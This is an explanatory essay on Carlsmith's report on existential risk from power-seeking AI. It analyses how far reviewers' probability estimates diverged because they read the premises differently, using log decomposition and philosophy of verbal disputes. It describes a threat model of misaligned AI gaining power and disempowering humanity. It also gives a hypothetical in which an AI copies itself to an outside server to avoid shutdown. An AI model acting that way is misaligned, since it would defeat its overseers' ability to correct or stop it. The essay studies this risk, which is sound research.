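# How much of the reviewers' disagreement over power-seeking AI risk came from reading the premises differently?

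## What were the reviewers asked to judge?

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the American grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, released a draft report on the danger that advanced AI systems might permanently take power from humans. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, and he wanted people to rate how likely it is that permanent loss of power would be another. Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the draft and give a probability for each step of its argument. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to above 77%.

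Two reviewers can end up that far apart because they have different expectations about the world, or because they understand the same premise differently. To distinguish these causes, we have to start with the wording of the premises and the conditions under which reviewers assigned probabilities to them.

Carlsmith starts from a broad picture in which intelligent agents are an extremely powerful force, and building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". He then narrows his focus to one mechanism, setting aside other ways in which AI could go badly. An agent that plans well will tend to find power useful for whatever it is trying to achieve, much as money helps with most human projects. If its objectives are wrong, it has a reason to gain power and to stop people from taking that power back. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean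 up but isn't trying to spread. In the post that announced the work, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he stressed that the views in it were his own, rough and unstable, and not those of Open Philanthropy.

### The six premises

Carlsmith mainly hoped to lay out the argument in a form people could debate, rather than to push a particular number. He therefore divided it into premises, so that someone who rejects the 5% has to show which premise they reject. The drawback is that a great deal depends on how each premise is worded, and much of that wording relies on two technical terms.

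The first is "APS system", where APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It has agentic planning, meaning it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It also has strategic awareness, meaning its model represents the effects of gaining and keeping power with reasonable accuracy.

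A system that runs research at a drug company would be an APS system if it designed experiments better than any human team, planned and carried out a two-year programme to bring a medicine to market, and had a model of the world good enough to include the fact that controlling the laboratory's budget would help it achieve more. A chess engine plans and beats every human, but it is not an APS system, because excelling at chess confers little power and its model of the board contains no budgets, owners or off-switches.

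This definition does not imply that an APS system is dangerous. Carlsmith made this point in his replies to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He remarked that a perfect butler also makes plans in pursuit of objectives, with strategic awareness (Soares 2021, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*).

The second term is "practically PS-aligned", where PS stands for power-seeking. Misaligned power-seeking means seeking power in ways the designers did not intend, because of problems with the system's objectives. A system is practically PS-aligned if it never does this on any input it actually receives. Suppose the drug-company system would copy itself to an outside server if a user told it that the company meant to switch it off. If nobody ever tells it this, it is practically PS-aligned. If one user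 does, and the system copies itself, it is practically PS-misaligned, even if it behaves well the rest of the time.

The table lists the six premises in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Each concerns the period up to 2070 and assumes that the premises above it are true. The last two columns give Carlsmith's own probability for each premise and the product of his probabilities up to that point.

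| Premise | The claim | Carlsmith | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | "it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems" | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | "there will be strong incentives to build APS systems" | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Developing APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned if deployed will be "much harder" than developing practically PS-misaligned ones (even if decision-makers don't know that they are misaligned) "which are at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway" | 40% | 20.8% |
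| High-Impact Failures | Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs "where they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways", say by causing over a trillion 2021 dollars of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | Part of that misaligned power-seeking, added up across systems, will grow "to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | "this disempowerment would constitute an existential catastrophe" | 95% | 5.1% |

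The multiplication works because every figure after the first is a conditional probability, the probability that a premise is true if all the earlier ones are. The chance of drawing two aces from a pack of cards is 4/52 times 3/51, where 3/51 is the chance that the second card is an ace if the first was. Carlsmith writes the condition after a vertical bar, so his product is P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2), and so on up to the sixth premise.

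This is quite an unnatural task for a reviewer. A person who thinks APS systems are unlikely before 2070 must count that doubt only in their Timelines estimate. To rate Alignment Difficulty, they have to assume that such systems are feasible and that people have strong reasons to build them, then judge how hard alignment would be. If they let the original doubt lower their later estimates too, they count it twice, and the overall probability comes out too low.

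Soares thought the format produced low totals almost regardless of the subject. A reviewer who tries to look reasonably uncertain at every step will give probabilities around 50%, and six such steps multiply to about 1.5%, while three give 12.5%. He calls this the multi-stage fallacy. Carlsmith replied that some arguments really do have many independent parts, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Multiplying the probabilities is appropriate there, he argued, and the skill lies in dividing an argument into parts that are really separate. Soares's complaint only partly explains the gap between reviewers. Nearly all the others worked through the same six steps, so a shared downward pull would lower their totals without spreading them out. It would widen the spread only if some reviewers conditioned more faithfully on the earlier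 steps than others, which is possible but hard to see from the figures.

The 5% is also narrower than a general "chance of doom", because it covers only futures in which all six premises hold. Carlsmith would raise it to include power-seeking catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. His own uncertainty about the figure ran from about 0.1% to about 40%.

### The questionnaire

Open Philanthropy gave reviewers a form with twenty numbered questions, the last two about permission to publish. It first asked them about the report as a whole: whether its project made sense and, if not, what was unclear; what the key argument was, in brief; and whether the report was clear, reasonable and convincing. The form then followed the report section by section. For each part, it gave a short recap, invited comments, and asked for a "rough probability" on the premise or premises that the part supported.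 Near the end, it listed Carlsmith's six figures, invited comments on them, and asked for the reviewer's own overall probability.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its instructions that the claims were "imprecisely operationalized", meaning that nobody had specified exactly which observations would make them true or false. It wanted only "a loose sense of your epistemic relationship to the claim in question", reasoning that even a rough number is better than a word like "plausible" or "unlikely". This is a sensible way to learn roughly where someone stands, but it doesn't reliably show whether two people who give 15% and 40% disagree about anything in particular.

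A footnote to the same instruction gives one way to interpret the numbers, using choices between lotteries. Its example is the belief that Kanye West has less than a 10% chance of being the next president. Holding this belief means preferring a ticket that pays $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 to a ticket that pays $10,000 if West wins. In principle, one could vary the number of winning faces until the person had no preference between the tickets. The die ticket's chance of winning would then equal the person's credence, or degree of belief, that West will win.

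The lottery works well for an election, since everyone will agree on who won. It works less well for Alignment Difficulty, because it makes the degree of belief precise without making the claim any more precise. A credence of 40% would mean indifference between a ticket that pays if the premise comes true and a ticket that pays on four faces of a ten-sided die. But somebody has to rule on whether aligned systems turned out to be "much harder" to develop, or only somewhat harder. Two people with identical expectations about the next fifty years could prefer different tickets because they expect different rulings.

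Reviewers also saw some of the premises in two versions. In the draft they had read, Carlsmith's second premise was that there would be strong incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, but the form has only "build". His third premise spelled out in full what the form shortens to "practically PS-aligned", a phrase defined in a footnote. The form also includes a remark, missing from the draft's statement of the premise, that decision-makers might not know a system is misaligned. The effects of these changes don't look intended, and a reader who knew the report well might overlook them, but two careful reviewers could have had slightly different sentences in mind.

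None of the questions covered how reviewers had understood "strong" or "much harder". The closest check was a request for a summary, which some reviewers answered more fully than others. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, wrote a long one and deliberately reworded parts of the argument so that any departure from the intended interpretation would show. Carlsmith replied that the summary was basically in line with what he meant, though in places more specific than he had in mind, notably on planning. Aschenbrenner (2021), who filled in the same form in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, wrote that the overall argument was clear and well laid out, but gave no summary. The instructions allowed short answers. Reviewers could also ask Carlsmith questions by email or on a call while they read.

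### The reviewers, and what happened after they answered

Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, posted the first ten reviews on 16 December 2021. Eight came from named people: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda, Soares, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Two were anonymous, one a software engineer on an AI research team and the other an academic computer scientist. Carlsmith added a review by the forecaster Eli Lifland in October 2022 and one by the philosopher Ben Levinstein in July 2023, which makes twelve. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this format. (A separate survey of 21 professional-grade forecasters followed in October 2023.)

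Carlsmith explained in a comment under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* how the twelve reviewers were chosen. Open Philanthropy approached a few because it expected them to disagree with the report, in one direction or the other, and wanted their best objections. Others came through a note to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, or in various other ways. Mainstream machine-learning researchers were not a priority. The reviewers are therefore not a representative sample of expert opinion, and some of the spread in their estimates was by design.

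The reviewers also differed in how familiar they were with the subject. Garfinkel and Soares had both given input on earlier stages of the project, according to Carlsmith's acknowledgments, whereas Aschenbrenner described himself as less familiar with the AI debate. Aschenbrenner's answers give his views as of about July 2021, while Levinstein's review was posted some months after the release of ChatGPT, so any difference between the two on Timelines may partly be due to AI developments in between.

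The figures were not independent of Carlsmith's either, because reviewers had read the report before they answered. Aschenbrenner kept three of Carlsmith's six numbers. On Alignment Difficulty he wrote "I'll accept Joe's 40% here", but added that he put the vast majority of that probability on systems that were only "subtly misaligned". Carlsmith replied that he did not see subtle misalignment as one of the main categories to consider. Both gave 40% while picturing rather different futures, so comparing only their figures would show agreement. Soares instead first rated a three-premise version from the report's appendix and reached 77%, then tried the six steps off the cuff and got about 69%.

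Carlsmith wrote replies into the reviews, many of them explaining what he had meant. For example, he told Garfinkel that the two of them were "working with different concepts of planning". If Garfinkel had then rated the premises again using Carlsmith's concept, the change would have shown how much the different reading had affected his numbers, but his form contains only his original figures. Aschenbrenner and Soares did not revise their figures either, although Soares answered several of Carlsmith's comments. For the other nine reviewers, the evidence is the published summary table, which gives one set of figures per person.

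The closest thing to a second look came later, in the comments under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Garfinkel wrote that the 0.4% implied by his answers had surprised him, and that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. The two figures differ by a factor of about five, even though the wording of the premises was the same. He suspected that the long chain of premises had lowered his answer. He added that he and Carlsmith had still not managed to understand each other's views about planning. Kokotajlo also described his real view as somewhat more pessimistic than the product of his six numbers.

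Carlsmith is the only person known to have changed his estimate. In his exchange with Soares, he said he was considering revising his probability for Disempowerment, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage might be more closely tied to full disempowerment than he had allowed. By May 2022 his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but the note he added to the report gives only the new total, not which premise had changed or why. The reviews contain only one set of estimates from each reviewer, so the evidence for how a reviewer understood a phrase has to come from the reasons they wrote beside the number, if they wrote any.

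## How far apart were the estimates, and which premises drove the gap?

The twelve stated totals ranged from 0.00002% to above 77%, but seven of them were between 0.4% and 12%, a factor of thirty apart. Thorstad's and the second anonymous reviewer's totals were far below that range, and Lifland's, Kokotajlo's and Soares's were well above it.

The table below gives the figures from the summary that Carlsmith published with *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The last column, added here, gives the product of the six figures in each row that has all six.

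| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.52% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.41% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | 43.5% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | 11.4% |
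| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% (about 35–40% for any AI-mediated existential catastrophe) | 30.0% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9.0% |
| Soares | 85% | none | 95%, assuming only Timelines | 95% for the last three premises together | merged | merged | above 77% | none |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.000022% |
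| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% | none |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Anonymous 2 | above 99% (possibly above 0.99%) | 50% | none | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% | none |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5.1% |

According to notes in the summary, Anonymous 2's Timelines answer is ambiguous and could be about 1% rather than about 99%. This reviewer may also have misinterpreted the Catastrophe premise, according to a second note.

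### The stated totals answer different questions

Open Philanthropy wanted reviewers to count only futures in which all six premises hold, so each reviewer's overall probability should equal the product of their six figures, apart from rounding. Seven of the nine reviewers with complete rows gave that product, and Levinstein was within a percentage point of it. Kokotajlo's figures multiply to 43.5%, but his stated total is 65%.

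The summary labels its totals "not necessarily calculated from previous premises", and they measure at least two different things. Most are the probability that all six premises come true. Kokotajlo's is closer to what he believed after deciding that the product of his premise probabilities was too low.

In a comment on the reviews, he attributed this to the multiple-stage fallacy, which also worried Soares. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute where Soares works, coined the name. Yudkowsky's example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six "stages of doom" that Trump would have to survive. Trump won the nomination the following year.

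The suspected error is in the later steps, where reviewers may lower their estimates again for a doubt they have already counted. A reviewer might give High-Impact Failures 50% because governments and companies seem fairly competent, forgetting that this optimism is less justified in a world where alignment has already proved hard. Soares makes a version of this argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He says that if the first stages of someone's story come true, their reasons for telling it probably had some merit, so the later conditional probabilities should be extreme.

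Before he tried the six-premise version, he guessed that it would give a lower total than his 77%. His figures were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, for a total of 69%. This was a weak test of his guess, since he knew which result he expected when he chose the numbers.

If Kokotajlo kept his 77% on Timelines, his other five figures would have to multiply to 84%, or average about 97% each, to reach his corrected total of 65%. The five figures he gave multiply to 57%.

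A stated total can also correctly exceed the product because it includes catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. Soares said his true figure was above 77% partly because of these cases, mainly those in which systems are deployed by accident despite never having looked attractive to deploy. In his replies, Carlsmith doubted that such scenarios made up close to half of the total risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, counting them would less than double anyone's product, which could be a large correction to an estimate of 43.5% but would explain very little of a millionfold gap.

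Carlsmith anticipated the problem and put shorter versions of the argument in the appendix to guard against it. When the forecasting company Good Judgment later gave a similar questionnaire to 21 forecasters, it also asked whether their product differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. The original reviewers weren't asked this, and of those with complete rows, only Kokotajlo and Garfinkel are on record as thinking their own product too low. Garfinkel's correction raises his figure by a factor of 5 and Kokotajlo's by a factor of 1.5, though Kokotajlo had less room to move because a probability can't exceed 100%. The corrections narrow the gap between them from a factor of more than 100 to about 30.

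The products are still better for comparing premises, because they measure the same thing for every reviewer and are the only totals that can be traced back to individual premises.

### Turning a product into a sum

Percentage points don't work as a measure of each premise's contribution, because each estimate is a product and the answer depends on the order in which we change the premises. Suppose we start with Garfinkel's 0.4% and replace his figures with Kokotajlo's one at a time. If we change Alignment Difficulty first, from 15% to 75%, the total rises to 2.0%, a gain of 1.6 points. If we change it last, the total rises from 8.7% to 43.5%, a gain of about 35 points. In both cases, the change multiplies the total by five.

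Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give it, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and that of 1,000 is 3. Multiplying 100 by 1,000 gives 100,000, whose logarithm is 5, the sum of the other two. In general log(a × b) = log a + log b. If P and Q are two reviewers' products, and p₁ to p₆ and q₁ to q₆ are their figures for the six premises, then

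log(P/Q) = log(p₁/q₁) + log(p₂/q₂) + … + log(p₆/q₆).

Each term on the right belongs to one premise. Dividing that term by the total on the left gives the premise's log share of the gap, which no longer depends on the order.

The drawback of a logarithmic scale is that it treats every tenfold difference alike, so the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 10% to 100%. Someone deciding how much to worry would hardly treat them the same. In percentage points, Kokotajlo's estimate is about as far from Garfinkel's (43.1) as from Thorstad's (43.5), but on the logarithmic scale it is three times as far from Thorstad's.

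### Two pairs of reviewers

Kokotajlo has the highest product and Thorstad the lowest. Garfinkel has the lowest after Thorstad, and unlike Thorstad he gave no figure under 15%.

| Premise | Kokotajlo ÷ Thorstad | Logarithm | Log share | Kokotajlo ÷ Garfinkel | Logarithm | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 1.03 | 0.01 | under 1% | 2.57 | 0.41 | 20% |
| Incentives | 4.5 | 0.65 | 10% | 1.13 | 0.05 | under 3% |
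| Alignment Difficulty | 750 | 2.88 | 46% | 5 | 0.70 | 34% |
| High-Impact Failures | 3 | 0.48 | 8% | 1.8 | 0.26 | 13% |
| Disempowerment | 190 | 2.28 | 36% | 3.17 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.12 | 6% |
| All six | about 2 million | 6.30 | | about 108 | 2.03 | |

Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment account for more than four fifths of the gap between Kokotajlo and Thorstad. If Thorstad had given Kokotajlo's 75% for Alignment Difficulty and changed nothing else, his total would have been about 0.017%. If he had also given Kokotajlo's 95% for Disempowerment, it would have been 3.1%, close to Tarsney's. Kokotajlo and Thorstad almost agree on Timelines and give the same figure for Catastrophe.

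These shares depend heavily on Thorstad's estimate of 0.1% for Alignment Difficulty. If it had been 1%, that premise's share would be 35% instead of 46%, and Disempowerment's would be larger, at 43%. Open Philanthropy had asked for rough probabilities, and few people can say confidently whether something they consider very unlikely has a 1% or a 0.1% chance.

In the comparison with Garfinkel, the disagreement is spread more widely across the premises. Alignment Difficulty still contributes the most, and Garfinkel called it his most important point of disagreement with Carlsmith. But Timelines, which hardly matters between Kokotajlo and Thorstad, accounts for a fifth of the gap. Incentives contributes almost nothing, because the difference between 80% and 90% is tiny compared with the overall factor of 108.

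### The group as a whole

Comparing reviewers in pairs is easy to follow, but someone has to choose the pairs. A calculation over the whole group avoids that choice but needs six usable numbers from each reviewer. This excludes three reviewers. Wallace gave no figure for Catastrophe, Anonymous 2 gave none for Alignment Difficulty and only upper or lower limits for most of the rest, and Soares gave only three numbers because he merged premises. Of the remaining nine, Thorstad is so far from the others that it makes sense to begin with the other eight.

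A premise's covariance share measures how closely the reviewers' figures for that premise track their totals. It equals Cov(log pᵢ, log P) / Var(log P), where pᵢ is a reviewer's figure for premise i and P is the product of their figures for all six premises. For Alignment Difficulty, each reviewer's contribution is the difference between their log pᵢ and the group's average, multiplied by the same difference for log P. Garfinkel is 0.55 below average on log pᵢ and 1.06 below average on log P, so he contributes +0.58. A reviewer who was low on the premise but high overall would contribute a negative amount. The eight contributions add up to 0.98. Squaring each reviewer's difference for log P and adding the results gives 3.97, which measures how spread out the totals are. Alignment Difficulty's share is therefore 0.98 / 3.97, or 25%. The six premises' shares add up to 100%.

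The first column of results is for the eight reviewers. The others show what happens when the group changes.

| Premise | Eight reviewers | With Thorstad | With Soares's quick six | Without Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 20% | 1% | 19% | 18% |
| Incentives | 2% | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 25% | 48% | 24% | 12% |
| High-Impact Failures | 17% | 6% | 18% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 25% | 36% | 24% | 26% |
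| Catastrophe | 11% | 0% | 10% | 15% |

(Columns may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

The disagreement is divided fairly evenly among the premises until Thorstad is added, after which two premises dominate, much as in his comparison with Kokotajlo. The nine-person figures therefore mostly describe how Thorstad differs from everyone else. Including Soares's off-the-cuff numbers would barely change the division, even though his product would be the highest in the group. Including Wallace would change it more. His five figures multiply to 1.7%, and if his missing figure for Catastrophe is set to 100%, his 10% on Timelines raises that premise's share from 20% to 27%.

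Even among the eight, individual reviewers have a lot of influence. Garfinkel supplies 0.58 of the 0.98 for Alignment Difficulty, and without him the share halves. Anonymous 1's 10% accounts for much of the figure for High-Impact Failures, which would fall from 17% to 11% without that reviewer. So the eight reviewers' estimates don't support ranking Alignment Difficulty against Disempowerment or Timelines.

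The result for Incentives is sturdier, since its share stays under 5% whichever one of the eight is removed. Their answers run from 50% to 90%, but the share is small because the highest answer is less than twice the lowest and the low answers didn't come from the people with the lowest totals. Nanda and Anonymous 1 gave 50%, while Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel, who ended up around half a percent, both gave 80%. Whatever these eight took "strong incentives" to mean, giving them all the same number for that premise would hardly bring their totals closer together. Thorstad, at 20%, is the only person whose reading of the phrase could change the numbers much, and even his answer accounts for only a tenth of his distance from Kokotajlo.

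About half of the spread among the eight reviewers' totals comes from correlation between their answers to different premises. If their answers to each premise had varied just as much but independently, the variance of the log totals would have been only 49% of what it was. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel are below average on Timelines, Alignment Difficulty, Disempowerment and Catastrophe, while Kokotajlo and Lifland are above average on all six premises. A view that bears on several premises, such as how well institutions cope with new technology, could legitimately produce this pattern. So could letting one doubt lower several answers, a mistake that conditional probabilities are supposed to prevent, and the estimates alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

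How the disagreement divides between premises also depends partly on where Carlsmith split the argument. Garfinkel found it hard to judge High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment separately, and told Open Philanthropy that he would rather skip the earlier premise and estimate permanent disempowerment directly. On those two premises, Aschenbrenner gave 65% and 20%, Garfinkel gave 50% and 30%, and Anonymous 1 gave 10% and 90%. Multiplying each reviewer's two estimates gives much closer results of 13%, 15% and 9%.

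Aschenbrenner made a similar point about the next boundary, telling Open Philanthropy that he would have put a lower probability on Catastrophe had he counted subtler losses of control as disempowerment. His total could have stayed the same while part of the gap shifted from one premise to the other. Log shares can be added, so the last three premises can be treated as a single step, as Soares did. That step would account for 53% of the spread among the eight, about twice as much as Alignment Difficulty. It would also overtake Alignment Difficulty in the gap between Kokotajlo and Garfinkel, by 43% to 34%.

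## How can a difference of reading be told from a difference of belief?

Kokotajlo's figure for Alignment Difficulty was five times Garfinkel's, perhaps because they expected different things to happen or because they set different bars for "much harder". Log shares show where the gap is but not what caused it. To find the cause, we need to fix the meaning of the wording while letting beliefs vary, and philosophers who study arguments about words have a fairly practical way to do this.

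### Banning the disputed word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), starts from a puzzle of William James's. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if going round means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were, so once somebody separates the two meanings, there is nothing left to argue about.

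Chalmers calls a dispute verbal, in a broad sense, when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. He wants this to cover cases where someone is simply mistaken about a word. Daniel Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, discusses an example of this kind from Brendan Balcerak Jackson. An American says that more than seven billion people live on earth, and a German speaker replies that there are far fewer, because he assumes that the English word "billion" means a million million, as the German *Billion* does. Both intend the ordinary English meaning, so strictly speaking the German speaker denies what the American asserts, and he is wrong, even though they have the same idea of how many people there are.

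Chalmers's test for such cases has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, and whose truth matters to the original dispute. Roughly, if they came to agree on the new sentence, either way, they would agree on the old one too.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about the world. If there isn't, it is probably verbal.

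In the population example, we ban "billion" and ask whether more than 7,000,000,000 people live on earth. Both speakers say yes, which settles the dispute. Suppose instead that the second speaker knew what "billion" means in English but had taken his figure of 5,000,000,000 from an old atlas. He would still say no to the question in digits, so explaining the word to him would not settle the dispute.

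The reviewers gave probabilities, so the test needs a small extension. If two people put the chance of heavy rain tomorrow at 60% and 30%, we can ban the word "heavy" and ask each for the chance of more than 10 millimetres. If both say 60%, the whole gap came from the word. If they say 60% and 50%, 10 of the 30 points remain, and the dispute was partly verbal. The result depends on the threshold, though, because a single replacement sentence tests only one point on the scale. The same two people might agree about 10 millimetres and disagree about 40 if only one of them believes that a storm is coming.

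Chalmers also allows for verbal agreement, in which two people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith both put Alignment Difficulty at 40%, and their agreement may be partly verbal, so the test is worth applying to matching estimates too.

Differences of meaning can still have practical consequences. Chalmers imagines a prize that pays out only if the man goes round the squirrel. People who agree about every movement of the man and the squirrel would then have a reason to argue, but they could settle it by finding out how "round" is used. Open Philanthropy's lottery tickets create the same situation.

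### Where the test can go wrong

Jenkins (2014), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, gives a rival definition that doesn't mention beliefs about meaning. On her account, two people are having a merely verbal dispute if they don't disagree about the subject matter but sincerely appear to, only because they use some piece of language differently. This avoids one of Cohnitz's objections to Chalmers, that young children use words competently before they have the concepts needed for beliefs about what words mean.

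In Jenkins's version, it is hard to decide what the subject matter is. Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, describes two people at opposite ends of a pub table. One says that Bernie Sanders won "the election" with 79.6% of the vote, and the other says 69.8%. The first means the Alaskan primary and the second means the Hawaiian one, so both are right. We can tell that the dispute is merely verbal only because we already know which primary each speaker meant.

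Miller identifies merely verbal disputes by looking at the common ground, meaning the claims that everyone in a conversation accepts and knows the others accept. In a merely verbal dispute, each person says something that is already common ground, and the other fails to recognise it. This works well in conversation, where people can ask each other questions. It is harder to apply to reviewers who filled in forms separately. Most of them weren't arguing with one another, and their numbers were compared later in a table. Chalmers's test suits them better because it needs only a new sentence and a new answer from each person.

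Chalmers admits that banning a disputed word might leave people with no way to state a real disagreement. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, two people with opposite moral views could no longer express them once it was banned, and their dispute would wrongly look verbal.

Cohnitz worries about the opposite mistake. He uses another of Chalmers's examples, in which Martians count any collection of objects as a further object. Shown two apples on a table, a human counts two objects and a Martian counts three. They could introduce separate words for the human and Martian ways of counting, and then agree on both totals. But each might still insist that only their own way captures what really exists. Cohnitz calls this a deep conceptual disagreement. It continues even when the word "object" is banned, although he thinks the two are still talking past each other.

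Neither problem should arise often with "strong" or "much harder", because both can easily be put in other words, or replaced with sums of money or lengths of time. The problems are more likely with "planning". Carlsmith and Garfinkel had trouble understanding each other on it, which could mean that they lacked shared words to state the difference.

### Why "strong" has no fixed bar

In an example from Chalmers, one person says that Michael Jordan is tall and another says that he isn't, although they agree on his height. The first means tall for an academic, and the second means tall for a basketball player.

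Linguists call "tall" a gradable adjective, because people can be more or less tall. On a common account, the adjective links each person to a degree on a scale, in this case a height, and "Jordan is tall" is true if his height reaches a certain standard. That standard comes from the context, especially from the group the speaker is comparing him with. Some gradable adjectives don't depend on context in this way. A glass is full when it reaches the top of its scale, and a towel is wet once it has any water on it. "Strong" behaves like "tall", because incentives have no obvious maximum and few people would call the faintest incentive strong.

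Readers don't have to choose a standard for "harder" by itself, because one task is harder than another if its difficulty is greater by any amount. Adding "much" means they do, because the sentence doesn't specify how large the difference has to be. "Attractive" needs a standard too, and its scale is less clear. A system could be attractive because it would earn money, bring prestige or win wars, and the reader has to decide how to weigh these.

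Let s be the strength of the incentives and t the lowest strength that a reader would call strong. The reader's credence in the Incentives premise is then P(s ≥ t). If a second reader has the same beliefs but a higher bar, u, their credence is lower by P(t ≤ s < u), the probability that the strength of the incentives lies between the two bars.

The gap between two readers' probabilities depends on what they believe about the incentives as well as on what they count as "strong". If both are nearly certain that the incentives will be enormous, they can disagree widely about what "strong" means and still give nearly the same probability. If they expect middling incentives, their probabilities will depend much more on how they read the word.

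Ecologists face a similar problem when they assess a species or habitat using loosely worded categories. In *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology*, Regan, Colyvan and Burgman (2002) separate uncertainty about the facts (epistemic) from uncertainty that comes from language (linguistic). They complain that earlier classifications in ecology dealt almost entirely with the epistemic kind. A probability naturally expresses doubt about the facts, but a reviewer who gives a premise 40% may also be unsure what the premise means. Four sorts of linguistic uncertainty affect the premises.

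| Kind | Everyday example | Phrase in the premises | What the reader has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness: a word has borderline cases | No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest | "much harder" | Whether, say, 30% more work is enough |
| Context dependence: the meaning changes with the setting | A tall academic may be a short basketball player | "strong incentives" | Which other technologies to compare with |
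| Ambiguity: a phrase has two or more distinct meanings | A bank may hold money or a river | "financially feasible" | Whether someone can afford to build the system, or whether it must also pay for itself |
| Underspecificity: a phrase leaves out a needed detail | "It will rain tomorrow" doesn't give a place | "superficially attractive to deploy" | Who has to find it attractive |

One phrase can have several of these problems. "Strong incentives" is vague even after a reader has picked a comparison, and the premise doesn't specify who has the incentives. Naming the comparison class removes the context dependence, but only a cut-off, which is bound to be somewhat arbitrary, removes the vagueness.

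When a premise is underspecified, we can predict the direction of the effect. A system that is attractive to every major developer is attractive to at least one, so a reader who requires only one developer is judging a weaker claim and, if consistent, can't give it a lower probability than the stronger one. We can't make such a prediction when a premise is vague, because a reader may have no precise threshold and might give a number between those that two precise thresholds would produce.

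### Two readers with the same beliefs

The later figures are conditional on the earlier premises, so a reader who sets a different bar for one premise also changes what the later premises mean. Suppose two readers take Timelines for granted and share the following beliefs about everything else.

| | Huge incentives | Moderate incentives | Weak incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 40% | 40% | 20% |
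| Chance of catastrophe in that case | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| Contribution to the total | 8% | 2% | 0% |

One reader counts both huge and moderate incentives as strong, and so gives the Incentives premise 80%. This reader then gives the later premises together 12.5%, which is the average risk across those two cases (10% divided by 80%). Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10%.

The other reader counts only huge incentives and gives the premise 40%. But for this reader, assuming that the premise is true means assuming that the incentives are huge, so the later premises together get 20%, and the product is 8%. The two readers differ twofold on this premise, but their products differ by only two percentage points.

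Those two points are the catastrophes that happen with moderate incentives. The high-bar reader thinks they are just as likely, but the six-premise argument no longer counts them, because on this reading its second premise is false in those cases. How much the product changes depends on how risky the cases between the two bars are. If moderate incentives brought no risk, the two products would be identical. If they were as dangerous as huge ones, the products would differ by the full factor of two, at 16% for the low-bar reader and 8% for the high-bar reader.

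All this assumes that the high-bar reader adjusts the later answers. If they give 40% for Incentives but keep 12.5% for the rest, their product falls to 5%, half the low-bar reader's. The two readers still share every belief about the world, and their risk estimates differ only because the high-bar reader made a mistake about conditional probability. A reviewer could easily make this mistake by borrowing Carlsmith's own figures for the later premises, which assumed that the earlier premises were true as Carlsmith understood them.

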